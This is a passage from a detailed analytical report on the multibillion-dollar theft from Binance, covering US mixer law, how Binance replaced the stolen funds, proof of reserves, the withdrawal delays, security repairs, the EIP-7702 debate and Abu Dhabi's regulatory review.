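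The FBI's 31 October request to block the thieves' addresses specifically included THORChain's node operators. Redbord called this "pretty extraordinary". crypto research regulation lab (2026), a Substack newsletter, pointed out that the FBI had not said which law would require them to comply.

### American law on mixing services

Prosecutors most often charge these services under section 1960 of the federal criminal code, which makes it a crime to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. It also covers any business, licensed or not, that transmits money it knows to be criminal. The maximum sentence is five years. Money laundering and sanctions charges carry up to 20 years but generally require stronger proof of intent.

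The cases are easiest when the mixer holds its customers' coins. Bitcoin Fog did, and in November 2024 a judge sentenced its operator, Roman Sterlingov, to twelve and a half years in prison for money laundering and related crimes. Kruw's coordinator never holds the coins, so the main legal question is whether Kruw transmits money.

The closest precedent is Samourai Wallet, whose founders ran a coinjoin coordinator. Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill pleaded guilty in July 2025 to conspiring to transmit money they knew came from crime, and were sentenced that November to five and four years in prison. Before they were charged, staff at FinCEN, the Treasury office that regulates money transmitters, had told prosecutors that Samourai probably didn't need a licence, because it didn't hold customers' coins. Because both men pleaded guilty, no appeals court ruled on that question. Prosecutors also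 had messages in which the founders encouraged criminals to use their service.

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that mix ether. In August 2025 a jury convicted one of its developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, but could not agree on the money laundering and sanctions charges. The Treasury had sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022. It lifted the sanctions in March 2025, after a federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that contracts nobody can change are not property that the Treasury can block. The ruling would give Kruw little protection, since he runs an ordinary server that he can change or switch off.

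The Justice Department also narrowed its policy in August 2025. A senior official said it would not bring new charges under the knowledge part of section 1960 over software that is truly decentralised, only automates trades between users, and gives no third party control of users' coins. Neither service fits that description well. Kruw runs a central server without controlling the coins, while THORChain has no central server but its operators jointly control the coins in its vaults.

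Kruw's greatest legal risk is probably what he knows about the funds passing through his service. In a 2025 public alert, the Secret Service named the service, reported that North Korea's Lazarus Group had mixed about $14.3 million there, and warned that knowingly processing illicit funds through a mixer is a crime. The Binance total there is already more than 20 times that amount. After the alert, the public blocklists and the complaints addressed to him by name, he would struggle to argue that he didn't know.

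THORChain's operators have had similar warnings. Those in the United States must also obey the sanctions on Lazarus, and the Treasury can impose civil penalties for violations even on people who didn't know whom they were dealing with. American authorities have less power over operators in other countries.

Police can sometimes shut down a service by seizing its servers. In spring 2025 German police did this to eXch, a swap service that had refused to block the Bybit coins, and confiscated €34 million in cryptocurrency. They could do the same to a coinjoin coordinator if they found its server. THORChain would be much harder to stop because its operators run many separate computers, and if a few go offline, the rest can keep running.

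## Covering customers' losses and reopening withdrawals

Binance replaced nearly all the stolen coins at its own expense within a week, and no customer's balance fell because of the theft. But customers had to wait three days to withdraw bitcoin and up to four weeks to withdraw some other tokens, in a month when crypto prices fell by about a fifth.

### The pledge of 30 October

In a notice at 02:23 UTC on 30 October, a little over six hours after the first transfer, Binance promised to "cover all losses from the SAFU fund and the company's funds". It was still working out how the attackers had got in. SAFU, the Secure Asset Fund for Users, is Binance's reserve for protecting users after a security breach.

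Binance owes customers their balances, and the theft didn't change those debts, but it left Binance with fewer coins to pay them. Overall, the shortfall was about 3.9% of what Binance held for customers, but it could have been much larger for individual tokens, depending on how much of each one Binance kept outside the emptied wallets. Binance therefore had to make up the loss token by token. For example, to cover XRP withdrawals with spare bitcoin, it would first have to sell the bitcoin and buy XRP.

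Other exchanges have passed such losses on to their customers. Bitfinex cut every balance by 36% in 2016, gave customers tokens that represented the debt, and finished buying them back about eight months later. Mt. Gox's customers waited more than ten years for the first bitcoin from its bankruptcy. Coins at an exchange generally lack the government insurance that covers bank deposits, so the pledge depended on Binance's own finances.

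### Where the money came from

In its update of 31 October, Binance (2026) named three sources of funds: part of SAFU, part of its Futures Insurance Fund and its corporate treasury. Daodu (2026) pointed out on 5 November, in *Binance Has Replaced 98% of the Hacked Coins*, that Binance had not disclosed how it split the cost between them.

Outside insurance doesn't seem to have helped cover the losses. *Binance resumes withdrawals after crypto heist* (Malinga, 2026) says experts assume it did, but no insurer is among the three sources. The confusion may come from the name of the Futures Insurance Fund, which is Binance's own money.

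Binance set up SAFU in July 2018 and funded it with a share of its trading fees. It used the fund after a May 2019 theft of about 7,000 bitcoin, then worth some $40 million. In early 2026 it converted the fund from stablecoins into about 15,000 bitcoin. If SAFU still held all of them on 30 October, they were worth about $1.15 billion, or 18% of the $6.3 billion loss.

Binance probably could not have spent the whole fund anyway. SAFU is held by Nest Clearing and Custody, Binance's own licensed company in Abu Dhabi, and part of it also serves as the capital that the regulator there requires. Keeping the fund in bitcoin is another weakness, because the fund loses value when crypto prices fall, which is when an exchange is more likely to be short of money.

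Brooks (2026) reports in *Binance Repays Users After $6.3B Hack, but SAFU Is Half Full* that SAFU held about $500 million on 3 December, or roughly 8,200 bitcoin at that week's price. The fund started with 15,000 bitcoin, so Binance would have spent about 6,800, worth some $520 million at the end of October. Binance had said it would use SAFU to buy the last 10% of the missing assets, and over the next few days the share it had replaced rose from 90% to 98%. Eight percent of $6.34 billion is $507 million, which is close to the first estimate. SAFU, the only fund named in the original pledge, therefore seems to have paid for about a twelfth of the loss.

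The Futures Insurance Fund normally protects people who trade futures, which are bets on a later price. Suppose a trader puts up $1,000 to bet that $10,000 worth of bitcoin will rise, and the price drops 12% before Binance can close the bet. The trader has lost $1,200, and the fund pays the missing $200 to the trader on the other side. If the fund runs out, Binance closes some of the winning traders' positions early, which is called auto-deleveraging.

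Binance said it had moved only the amount above what its risk rules require, so futures traders still have the protection it considers necessary. They have less protection than before, though, and Binance didn't say how much less. This is the only way customers may have borne a little of the loss, by taking on extra risk.

Most of the money must have come from the treasury. Binance said it had set aside more than $6.34 billion and already held about $5 billion of that in the affected tokens. Five billion is 79% of the loss, close to the 80% that Binance said it had covered before its 31 October update. It could have reached that level by assigning customers coins it already owned, which would explain how it replaced so much in two days. Binance bought the remaining $1.3 billion or so, partly in thinly traded tokens, on the open market and through over-the-counter brokers.

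| Binance's statement | Share replaced | Still missing, on a loss of $6.34 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 31 October update | About 80% | $1.27 billion |
| 31 October | 90% | $630 million |
| 1 November | About 95% | $320 million |
| 3 November | 98% | $130 million |

The date of the last figure is doubtful. In its 3 November report, Binance wrote that it had replaced 98% "as of 31 October 2026", but its own updates put the share at 90% on 31 October and 95% on 1 November. A news summary published alongside EconoTimes' *Binance Reopens Cryptocurrency Withdrawals After October Security Incident* (2026) gives 4 November for the 98%. Binance most likely reached 98% around 3 November and attached the date of its latest reserves check to the figure. The difference hardly matters for customers, but the earlier date makes the replacement look several days faster than it was.

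### What the theft will cost Binance in the end

Binance's final loss depends on how much of the $2.85 billion in frozen tokens it recovers. It had to replace those too, because it could not pay customers with tokens locked at a thief's address.

| What comes back | Amount returned | Final cost to Binance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | $6.34 billion |
| The USDT that Tether froze | $1.57 billion | $4.77 billion |
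| That USDT and the USDC in the American forfeiture case | $2.74 billion | $3.60 billion |
| Everything frozen by 3 November | $2.85 billion | $3.49 billion |

Even in the best of these cases, Binance loses 55% of the original amount. It also cannot use the frozen money in the meantime. At an illustrative annual interest rate of 4%, a freeze on $2.85 billion costs it about $9.5 million a month.

Outsiders can't tell how easily Binance can afford to cover the losses, because it is private and doesn't publish its earnings. It survived a bill of similar size in 2023, when it agreed to pay $4.3 billion to settle American criminal and civil cases over money laundering controls and sanctions. Coinbase, the largest American exchange, files public accounts with the US securities regulator. Daodu puts its cash at $9 billion, enough to cover a theft of this size.

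Binance has also promised to bring SAFU back to about $1 billion, but its 31 October update gave no date, and on 3 December the fund held half that amount. When Binance moved SAFU into bitcoin, it said it would top the fund up to $1 billion if falling prices took it below $800 million. That rule was meant for price changes, not spending, but a shortfall leaves customers in the same position either way. Another theft the size of September's at Bitget, about $350 million, would use up 70% of the 3 December balance. Binance could presumably draw on its treasury again, though nobody outside the company knows how much is left there.

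### How proof of reserves works

Binance has asked customers to judge its recovery by its proof of reserves, a published check that an exchange holds assets at least equal to its customers' balances. Many exchanges adopted such checks after FTX, then one of the largest, collapsed in November 2022 and turned out to have spent its customers' money.

For each token, the check compares the number of coins in the exchange's wallets with the number it owes its customers. Anyone can add up the coins in the wallets on the public ledgers once the exchange has named its addresses. The amount owed is harder to prove, because the exchange can't publish every customer's balance.

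To get around this, the exchange condenses the list of balances into one short value using a hash function, which turns any data into a fixed-length string of characters. Changing even one digit of the data produces a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the data.

Suppose an exchange has four customers. Ana has 4 bitcoin, Ben has 3, Chen has 2 and Dita has 1. The exchange hashes each customer's record separately. It then joins Ana's hash to Ben's and hashes the result, and does the same with Chen's and Dita's. It joins and hashes those two results to get a single value called the root, then publishes the root with the total of 10 bitcoin.

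To check that the list includes him, Chen needs two values from the exchange, Dita's hash and the joint hash for Ana and Ben. He hashes his own record, combines it with those values in the right order and compares the result with the published root. If they match, the list contains his 2 bitcoin, and he has learned nothing about the other customers' balances. This structure, called a Merkle tree, works well for very long lists, since a customer would need only 29 values even if all 335 million of Binance's registered users were on the list.

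The tree alone doesn't show that the total is right. A dishonest exchange could invent a fifth customer with a balance of minus 2 bitcoin, which would lower the total to 8. Binance therefore adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically, without revealing the underlying data, that the balances add up to the published total and that no customer's overall balance is negative.

If customers hold 10 bitcoin at the exchange and its wallets contain 10.2, its bitcoin reserves are 102% of customer balances. At 100% or more, the exchange could have paid every customer's balance in that token at the time of the check.

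### What Binance published after the theft

Binance recorded its wallets and balances at 00:00 UTC on 31 October, a day after it cancelled the attackers' control of Binance 14. It reported full backing for ten tokens: bitcoin, ether, USDT, BNB, SOL, USDC, XRP, USD1, RLUSD and Zcash. By 5 November it had widened the check to 44 tokens, according to Daodu.

Customers could not check either set of figures straight away. Binance needed 40 to 50 hours to calculate the zero-knowledge proof for the ten tokens, and expected to finish by 3 November. It reopened bitcoin withdrawals on 1 November, so anyone deciding that day whether to leave had to rely on Binance's word for the total it owed. The proof for 44 tokens would take another 50 to 60 hours after 5 November.

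The wider check still didn't cover everything the attackers took. They took ether and 63 other kinds of token from Binance 14 alone, so at least 20 of these weren't among the 44 checked. Those tokens were probably worth little compared with the rest, but their holders had the least evidence that Binance could pay them. On 26 November Binance said customer assets were fully backed and again referred users to its proof-of-reserves page.

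Binance has refused to name the addresses that hold the replacement coins, and CertiK, a blockchain security firm, said it could not verify the replacement independently. Customers don't need those addresses to check whether Binance can pay them, because coins of the same kind are interchangeable and a complete proof of reserves would cover both old and new coins. But the addresses would help to show whether Binance already owned the replacement coins, bought them or borrowed them. The refusal is hard to justify on security grounds, since Binance already publishes its wallet addresses for the reserves check.

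### What proof of reserves cannot show

The check covers only what an exchange owes its customers in the listed tokens. An exchange can pass it while owing large sums to lenders, suppliers or governments. If the exchange then went bankrupt, those creditors might compete with its customers for the same coins, depending on the law and the customers' contracts. Binance notes that the check doesn't include its Futures Insurance Fund, because that is the company's own reserve. The check also doesn't show the treasury that paid for most of the replacement.

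A proof of reserves counts borrowed coins the same as owned ones. After the Bybit theft, other exchanges and large holders lent Bybit ether, and three days later Bybit could show full backing. This wasn't dishonest, since Bybit disclosed the borrowing and customers could withdraw the coins. But Bybit still owed the ether to its lenders, so the proof showed that it could pay withdrawals but not that it had absorbed the loss. Binance says it used its own money, and the 79% that it already held makes this plausible, but a proof of reserves can't confirm it.

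Each check also covers only a single moment. An exchange could borrow coins the day before and return them the day after. A theft can also happen between two checks. A check at 20:22 UTC on 29 October would have counted every coin in Binance 14, even though the attackers had already controlled the wallet for about a minute. They emptied it two minutes later.

Finally, the list of balances depends on customers to check it. Suppose 1% of customers look for their own record. If an exchange leaves out 1,000 customers, the chance that none of them notices is about 1 in 23,000. If it leaves out ten, the chance is about 90%. An exchange would therefore find it nearly impossible to hide a debt to millions of small customers, but it could fairly easily hide a large debt to a few big customers, especially if those customers have agreed not to look.

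An audit of the whole company would answer most of these questions, because auditors examine its debts as well as its coins. Until Binance publishes one, the evidence does not fully support its statement that "user funds are safe". Binance very probably holds the coins it owes in the major tokens, but its financial strength after a loss of this size remains unknown.

### Reopening withdrawals

Binance first said it would reopen withdrawals within 48 hours. It met that target for bitcoin, but some other tokens took almost four weeks.

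| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 October | Binance suspends withdrawals during the theft |
| 30 October | It sets a target of 48 hours for reopening |
| 1 November | Bitcoin withdrawals reopen |
| 5 November | Binance is reopening further assets gradually |
| 13 November | Binance's target date for six tokens |
| 26 November | Binance says it has restored withdrawals, with a few networks still paused |

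Binance restored withdrawals starting with the tokens customers had used most in the previous week, as Malinga reported, and checked each combination of token and network before reopening it. This gave the most people access soonest, but holders of unpopular tokens waited longest, and those tokens are the hardest to sell in the meantime. Binance warned that some early withdrawals might be slow or fail, and told customers to try again after a short time.

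On 26 November Binance blamed the remaining pauses on maintenance and scheduled upgrades and said they affected a very small share of normal withdrawal traffic. The explanation is believable, because exchanges often pause networks for these reasons, but customers still could not withdraw tokens on the paused networks.

Bybit never closed withdrawals after its theft in 2025, and processed some 350,000 requests in about half a day. The difference probably has more to do with how the thieves got in than with how well the companies prepared. Bybit lost coins from a cold wallet, and the hot wallets that paid its customers still worked. The Binance attackers had got into the service that signs payments from the hot wallets. If Binance had reopened before replacing the affected systems, it could have given the attackers another chance to take customers' coins. Closing withdrawals for a few days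 was clearly right. It is harder to judge whether the last tokens needed four weeks, because Binance hasn't explained what held up each one.

### Whether Binance suspended deposits

Binance briefly suspended withdrawals. In its 30 October notice, it listed among its precautions that it had "temporarily suspended deposits and withdrawals". Reuters' reporting conflicts with this, as does Malinga's account of the 1 November update, in which deposits stayed open throughout the incident.

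The notice is the better evidence for the first night, because Binance wrote it within hours of the theft and had no reason to announce a suspension it hadn't imposed. The later update doesn't necessarily contradict it. NigerianEye's *Binance to resume withdrawals in phases* (2026), which covers the same update, reports in the present tense that deposits "remain open". Binance had therefore reopened deposits by 1 November at the latest, and "throughout" is probably either a reporter's paraphrase or an overstatement by the company.

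Coins that people sent to Binance during the suspension were not lost. Binance only waited longer than usual before adding them to customers' balances.

### Prices after the theft

Bitcoin and ether each fell by a little more than 3% on the night of the theft, and by about another fifth by 1 December. The timing doesn't support blaming the theft for the whole fall.

By 7 November, according to Elliptic, the thieves had turned $175 million into about 2,300 bitcoin, which implies a price of roughly $76,000 each, almost the same as the low on 30 October. By 20 November the price was about $64,500. Most of the fall therefore happened more than a week after the theft, when its size was already public and Binance had replaced 98% of the coins.

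Share prices were falling too. On 5 November the ticker above Daodu's article showed the S&P 500 index of large American companies down 4.2% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 down 6.1%, over an unstated period. Investors who are selling shares often sell crypto as well.

The thieves' sales could have added to the decline, although prices show little sign of it. The thieves were selling ether to buy bitcoin, which should have pushed ether down relative to bitcoin, but the two fell by almost the same percentage. Binance's purchases of replacement coins would have supported prices slightly at the start of the month. The theft may also have made people less willing to hold crypto, but nobody can separate that effect from the rest of the market's fall.

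BNB is a better measure of confidence in Binance, because the token's main use is to get discounts on the exchange's fees. It stood at $705 on 5 November, down 4% from about $734 a week earlier. It was also 48.5% below its October 2025 record of $1,370, but nearly all of that decline came before the theft. When FTX failed in 2022, its token lost most of its value within days. BNB's small fall suggests that traders expected Binance to survive, although they could not know whether the company had sold any of its own BNB to pay for the replacement coins.

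Dollar totals are a poor guide to how many customers left. Nobody could withdraw for the first three days, so requests built up and then went out in stages as Binance reopened each token. Prices also fell. An untouched bitcoin wallet lost a fifth of its dollar value between 30 October and 1 December, which would look like withdrawals on a chart in dollars. Counting coins instead corrects for the price fall, but not for the delay in withdrawals.

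### What the delay cost a customer

Customers could almost certainly still trade while withdrawals were closed. Binance's notice of 30 October suspended deposits and withdrawals but didn't mention trading. A customer could therefore swap a falling token for another on Binance, but couldn't withdraw either one.

Suppose a customer held 1,000 units of a small token worth $10 each on 30 October, and Binance didn't reopen its withdrawals until 26 November. If the token fell 22%, as ether did, the holding's value dropped from $10,000 to $7,800. The delay appears to have cost the customer $2,200.

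The customer could have avoided most of that loss. At a typical trading fee of 0.1%, selling the token for a stablecoin on 30 October would have cost about $10 and preserved almost $10,000. A customer who wanted to leave Binance could have sold the token for bitcoin, withdrawn the bitcoin on 1 November and, to keep the same investment, bought the token again on another exchange. This would have taken three or four trades and cost $30 to $40 in trading fees, plus a network fee and perhaps some tax. A customer who kept the token on Binance lost $2,200 because its price fell, and would have lost the same amount if the token had been in a private wallet.

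This calculation is too favorable to Binance in a few cases. Small tokens have few buyers, so a large sale pushes down the price. If selling $10,000 worth lowered the price by 3%, getting out would have cost another $300.

When an exchange closes withdrawals, a token can also become cheaper there than elsewhere. Traders would normally buy the cheap token, withdraw it and sell it on another exchange, soon closing the price gap, but now they can't withdraw it. At Mt. Gox, which stopped bitcoin withdrawals in February 2014, bitcoin fell to a small fraction of its price on other exchanges before the company collapsed, mainly because customers feared they would never get their coins. Binance's pledge and BNB's steady price make a discount of that kind unlikely here, though a smaller one in thinly traded tokens is quite possible.

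Customers who needed their coins somewhere else had a bigger problem. Someone with a loan on a lending platform has to add collateral when prices fall, or the platform sells the existing collateral. A borrower whose spare coins were on Binance could not have withdrawn them before 1 November. After that, the borrower could have traded them for bitcoin and withdrawn it. Most of the price fall came later, so relatively few borrowers should have lost collateral for this reason. A business that used Binance to pay staff or suppliers in crypto would have had trouble from the first day.

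For everyone else, the main harm was that they could not withdraw their funds. Between 29 October and 1 November, customers had to trust a company that had just lost $6.3 billion and did not yet know how. Binance turned out to be able to pay, so the risk caused them no loss, but they had no choice about taking it.

The delay also helped scammers, because fake offers to release or protect coins are most convincing to someone who has been waiting weeks for them. When Binance announced the reopening on 26 November, it warned that it would never ask customers to pay for faster withdrawals or to move their money to a "Binance vault", EconoTimes reported.

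### Claims for compensation

Binance has pledged to cover the stolen funds, but neither its notice of 30 October nor its update of 31 October offers compensation for the delay. Customers don't appear to have sued over the delay by early December. The standard disclaimer under the notice states that Binance "is not liable for any losses you may incur". Such a disclaimer doesn't always protect a company from liability, especially where consumer law is strong, but it suggests that Binance would deny liability.

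A customer who sued would have to show how much money the delay cost them. Courts and arbitrators usually exclude losses that the claimant could reasonably have avoided, so being able to sell on Binance would weaken most claims based on falling prices. In the example above, the customer might recover the $30 or $40 in fees and the $300 from the poor sale, but probably not the $2,200. The borrower who could not add collateral and a business that missed payments would have better cases, but both would still have to answer Binance's argument that it closed withdrawals to protect them.

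Even a good claim can be hard to bring, as an earlier dispute shows. On 19 May 2021 Binance's platform failed during a crash in crypto prices, and some futures traders could not close their positions before losing their money. Binance's terms sent disputes to arbitration in Hong Kong, which would have cost many of them more than they could hope to win. Hundreds of traders had to organise and find an outside investor to pay for the case. Their argument was stronger than that of most customers in 2026, because they had no way to sell.

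Binance could compensate customers for the delay without waiting for anyone to sue. At 4% annual interest, a customer owed $10,000 for the full 28 days would receive about $31. Paying the same rate on all $162.8 billion in custody for the three days when nobody could withdraw would cost about $54 million, less than 1% of what Binance spent replacing the stolen coins.

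## Security repairs and the response of other firms and regulators

By 3 November Binance had rebuilt or replaced the systems the attackers had passed through. It was still reviewing the signing service's rules and the controls on its hot wallets, which will largely determine how much a future intruder could take. Other exchanges have made small changes, and the Abu Dhabi regulator that oversees Binance's global platform is reviewing the company's controls.

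### What Binance has repaired

Binance said in its 3 November report that it had closed the entry points it had found, rebuilt or replaced the systems on the attack path, tightened its control of staff devices, strengthened the risk controls on its wallet services and expanded its use of AI to detect unusual behaviour. It gave few details and said it would withhold some so that attackers could not use them. The repairs still roughly match the failures that Binance described.

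| Failure | Repair on Binance's list |
|---|---|
| June: an engineer installs tampered software | Tighter device controls |
| After June: the attackers know who works on the wallets | None |
| September: security software misses malware on a second engineer's computer | Tighter device controls, wider anomaly detection |
| 20 October: the attackers use an internal AI tool to take over two wallet engineers' machines | Entry points closed, systems rebuilt or replaced |
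| 29 October: the signing service accepts transfers from outside the withdrawal process | Stronger risk controls on wallet services |
| 29 October: the signing service signs a permission for an unknown smart contract | None yet, "signing policy coverage" under review |
| 29 October: hot wallets hold at least $6.3 billion | None yet, hot wallet controls under review |
| 29–30 October: cancelling that permission takes more than three hours | None yet, incident response under review |

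The June break-in began when the engineer searched the web for a popular AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that developers use to install other software. A company can prevent this by letting work computers run only software it has approved, though engineers dislike the rule because they constantly need new tools. Binance hasn't said whether its new device controls include such a rule.

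After the attackers learned about the engineer's colleagues in June, Binance could have treated the whole wallet team as the likely next target and monitored their machines more closely.

Richard Teng, Binance's co-chief executive, has pointed to human behaviour as a weakness, citing malicious downloads and fake job interviews, according to EconoTimes' *Abu Dhabi FSRA Reviews Binance Controls After $6.34B Hack* (2026). That explains how the attackers got in, but not why they could take so much. Binance stopped dozens of similar attempts this year but not this one, so an exchange of its size has to assume that attackers will sometimes control an engineer's computer.

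The repair to the signing service is therefore the most important one. Such a service can check each request against rules before signing it. For example, it can require a matching withdrawal in the customer records or limit how much it sends in an hour. Five hot wallets lost $292 million of XRP in four minutes. With a limit of $10 million an hour for each wallet, the thieves could have taken at most $50 million of it in that time. The right limit depends on how much customers withdraw in a busy hour, and Binance hasn't published its limits.

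Limits also fail if the thief can change them. The attackers had one engineer's computer and another's credentials, so a limit that either engineer could change alone would not have delayed them for long. Exchanges can require several people to approve each change, or delay every change by a day. Binance's phrase "enhanced wallet-service risk controls" is too vague to show which of these measures, if any, it covers.

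Better detection would have helped on 29 October only if a person or program had acted on the alert within minutes. An automatic stop would be faster than a human response, but a false alarm would block customers' withdrawals, possibly for hours. Binance doesn't say whether its expanded detection can halt signing without a person's approval.

### The outside reviews

On 3 November Binance said its findings would be "subject to further independent review". By 24 November it had engaged Google's Mandiant, the Vietnamese firm Verichains and SlowMist, a blockchain security firm founded in China. Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnamese cybersecurity firm selected to review Binance security after $6.3bn heist* (2026) describes Verichains' task as a comprehensive independent security review.

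The reviews seem to cover mainly Binance's defences from now on. They will validate its current security infrastructure and assess its future security, according to iProUP's *Binance contrata a Mandiant, SlowMist y Verichains para otra revisión de seguridad* (2026), and EconoTimes reports that outside specialists will evaluate the steps taken since the breach. Customers need to know whether the repairs work. But reviewers could approve the rebuilt systems without checking the account of the fake interview, the internal AI tool or the signing requests, and that account still comes almost entirely from Binance.

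Two of the firms previously investigated the Bybit theft, Verichains for Bybit and Mandiant for Safe, the company whose wallet software the thieves had tampered with. Five days after the theft, Bybit published preliminary reports in which Verichains and another firm, Sygnia, traced the malicious code to Safe's servers. Outsiders could partly confirm this from archived copies of Safe's web page.

Binance has been much slower than Bybit, though its investigators have a harder task. Bybit's had to find one tampered web page, while Binance's have to reconstruct several months of intrusion from machines on which the attackers destroyed their traces. None of the three firms appears to have published findings by 7 December, more than five weeks after the theft, and Binance doesn't seem to have set a date or said whether it will release the full reports. In its first notice, Binance promised a "detailed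 technical post-mortem" once the investigation was complete. That document is more likely than a review of the new defences to settle the remaining questions about the theft, especially if the outside firms sign it.

### The argument over EIP-7702

EIP-7702 has received some of the blame for the theft because the attackers used an EIP-7702 delegation to empty Binance's main Ethereum wallet. Blockaid's chief executive said the attackers could have stolen the funds without the feature, though it may have helped them get past safeguards.

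An EIP-7702 authorisation could have helped the attackers get around limits on transfer size. An ordinary transfer states an amount and a recipient, so a signing service can refuse one that is too large or going to a strange address. An EIP-7702 authorisation specifies only the blockchain, the contract's address and the account's nonce, a counter that goes up with each transaction, so a rule against transfers above $10 million has no amount to check.

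Critics can also cite the trading firm Wintermute, which found within weeks of the feature's launch in May 2025 that more than 97% of delegations were to contracts with identical code. Thieves used these contracts to empty accounts automatically. A delegation also keeps working after the victim shuts down its own servers, as Binance discovered.

Developers mainly reply that a thief has to defeat the account's security first. Derek Chiang, founder of ZeroDev, which makes software for this kind of wallet, said an attacker needs either the private key or a valid signed authorisation, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum's EIP-7702 Lets Wallets Group Actions With Signed Authorization* (2026). Anybody who can get such a signature can usually get one for an ordinary transfer. The same argument explains Wintermute's figure, because those thieves already had the keys and used delegations to save themselves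 work. Chiang's company benefits if the feature has a good reputation, but his description of how it works is correct.

The evidence from 29 October mostly supports the developers. The attackers took the XRP, SOL and bitcoin with ordinary transfers on blockchains that have no EIP-7702. On Ethereum, they used the feature against at least one address but ordinary transfers against others, according to *How the Binance hack happened on-chain on Ethereum* (Tomlin, 2026). One of those transfers moved 28,000 ether out of Binance 16. If Binance had limits on single transfers, they were too high to stop that one or the loss of 18,270 bitcoin within one block.

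The feature didn't save the attackers much time either. Without it, emptying Binance 14 would have taken about 64 signed transfers, one for ether and one for each of the 63 tokens. Software can request those within seconds, and Ethereum adds a new block every 12 seconds. The delegation's persistence was more useful to them, because they used it again to reach the USDC in Binance's custody account. But because of Circle's freeze, even this added little to what they kept.

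The Bybit theft also supports the developers' position. About three months before EIP-7702 took effect, Bybit's staff also signed away control of a wallet, a smart contract with an upgrade function that served the same purpose. Removing EIP-7702 would still leave many other wallets open to that method.

So far, the theft appears to have led to no formal proposal to withdraw or change the feature. Withdrawing it would require Ethereum's operators to install new software and would break the accounts that already depend on the feature. A compulsory waiting period before a delegation takes effect would be a milder change, but users would lose the convenience of setting up a delegation and using it in the same transaction. An hour's wait would not have saved Binance 14, because Binance needed more than three hours that night to cancel the permission.

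Exchanges can fix most of the problem themselves by having their signing services refuse every authorisation except those for contracts on a short approved list. This attack should have been easy for Binance's service to detect, because the service signed 50 of these authorisations for one wallet, and a hot wallet that pays customers has no obvious need for even one. Binance says the attackers used the authorisations to manipulate the nonce. They probably needed so many because an authorisation works only if it has the right nonce, and a busy wallet's nonce keeps changing. Services designed before May 2025 may have no rule for this type of message, so other exchanges should check theirs.

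### What other companies changed

Rivals responded within a day, mostly with small steps. Coinbase adjusted the systems that store its keys offline "solely out of an abundance of caution", and Kraken said it was watching industry incidents for lessons, according to AsiaOne's *Crypto exchanges call for quick moves to bolster defences after Binance heist* (2026). Coinbase's change would not have prevented the Binance theft, which involved hot wallets, but it is more relevant to an attack like the one on Bybit's cold wallet. Harry Donnelly, who runs the crypto risk software company Circuit, told reporters that firms were planning more staff training against fake recruiters and similar tricks.

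Aave, a lending platform run by smart contracts, made the most drastic change. It briefly restricted new deposits and borrowing across its markets (Crypto Research Regulation Lab, *Binance's $6.4 billion hack*, 2026). The thieves had already deposited some of their USDT there. A thief can use a lending platform to exchange a token that its issuer can freeze for one that nobody can freeze. If the platform lends up to 75% of a deposit's value, for example, a thief can deposit $100 million in USDT, borrow $75 million in ether and not repay the loan. The platform keeps the USDT, and the thief gives up $25 million in exchange for holding the rest in a token that Tether cannot freeze.

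Selling was cheaper, at least for the first few hundred million dollars. The thieves sold $325 million in USDT for about $285 million in ether, a loss of 12%. The newsletter calls this discount the price of moving money beyond an issuer's reach, but that explains only part of it. Any seller who rushed that much through decentralised exchanges would have received a bad price, even with no threat of a freeze.

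Aave's restriction closed one of these exits, but it also affected honest users. With new deposits blocked, borrowers could not add collateral while prices were falling, although they could still reduce their risk by repaying part of the loan. A short halt on the night of a $6.3 billion theft seems a reasonable trade-off, but a long one would have put borrowers at real risk.

Star Xu, the chief executive of the exchange OKX, called for a real-time system through which companies could share alerts, coordinate a response and temporarily freeze suspect funds. The industry does not appear to have agreed to build it by early December. TRM Labs' Beacon Network already distributes alerts, so the shared freeze is the new part of Xu's idea. The companies would have to agree on who can order a freeze, how long it lasts and who pays when an innocent customer's funds are frozen.

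Such a system would rarely stop the theft itself. TRM Labs and Chainalysis told reporters that most of the Binance money left in around 20 minutes. But the system could save more of the money afterwards, since even Tether's first freeze came more than half an hour after Blockaid's alarm.

### Abu Dhabi's review

The Financial Services Regulatory Authority (FSRA), which regulates Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, authorised Binance's global platform in December 2025, through separate companies for trading, for clearing and custody, and for brokerage. The FSRA was dealing with the largest crypto theft on record less than 11 months later.

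In its first statement, on 30 October, the FSRA said it was monitoring the unauthorised withdrawals and working with Binance. Its priorities were protecting clients and keeping markets orderly (Ata, 2026, *FSRA confirms close engagement with Binance following security breach*). Orderly markets were a concern because customers withdrew about $5 billion in the first days (Popowicz, 2026, *UAE regulator working with Binance after crypto heist*).

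The FSRA is reviewing Binance's governance, its use of outside suppliers and its handling of hot and cold wallets, according to The News International's *Binance faces top regulator review over governance after $6.3B heist* (2026). Wai Lum Kwok, the official in charge of authorisation, called the theft a "very serious event" and praised Binance for keeping its clients informed.

The review covers how Binance approves and supervises suppliers and what protections it requires from them. Kwok said the regulator had not found that outsourcing contributed to the breach, and Binance's account doesn't blame a supplier. The regulator still has good reason to look at suppliers, because the thieves who robbed Bybit and DMM Bitcoin got in through companies that provided wallet software.

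The part about wallets could lead to the most useful change. Kwok told Reuters that all the stolen funds came from hot wallets, EconoTimes reported, so the theft was this large partly because Binance kept at least $6.3 billion in them. He also said the attackers stole no wallet keys, which supports Binance's version over Blockaid's theory that a key was copied. He didn't say whether the FSRA had checked this itself or was relying on what Binance had told it.

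The FSRA can fine a company, restrict its business or withdraw its authorisation. It hasn't announced any penalty or said when the review will finish. It is partly reviewing its own work, since it approved Binance's arrangements less than a year before the theft. Publishing the findings would help address that concern.

The Abu Dhabi regulator has also proposed guidelines to protect customers' money when financial institutions use decentralised finance, or DeFi (Al-Minshawi, 2026, *Abu Dhabi regulator proposes guidelines to protect customer funds in DeFi transactions*). The guidelines were still a proposal on 29 November. They deal with a different risk, and nothing suggests that the regulator wrote them in response to the theft.

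### Custody rules in Asia

Several Asian governments had already limited how much an exchange can keep in hot wallets. Those limits don't apply to Binance's global platform, but they suggest what a similar rule in Abu Dhabi could achieve. The table applies them to the $162.8 billion that Binance reported in custody for 2025.

| Place | Most that an exchange may keep outside cold wallets | Limit for a company of Binance's size |
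|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 2% | $3.3 billion |
| Japan | 5% | $8.1 billion |
| South Korea | 20% | $32.6 billion |

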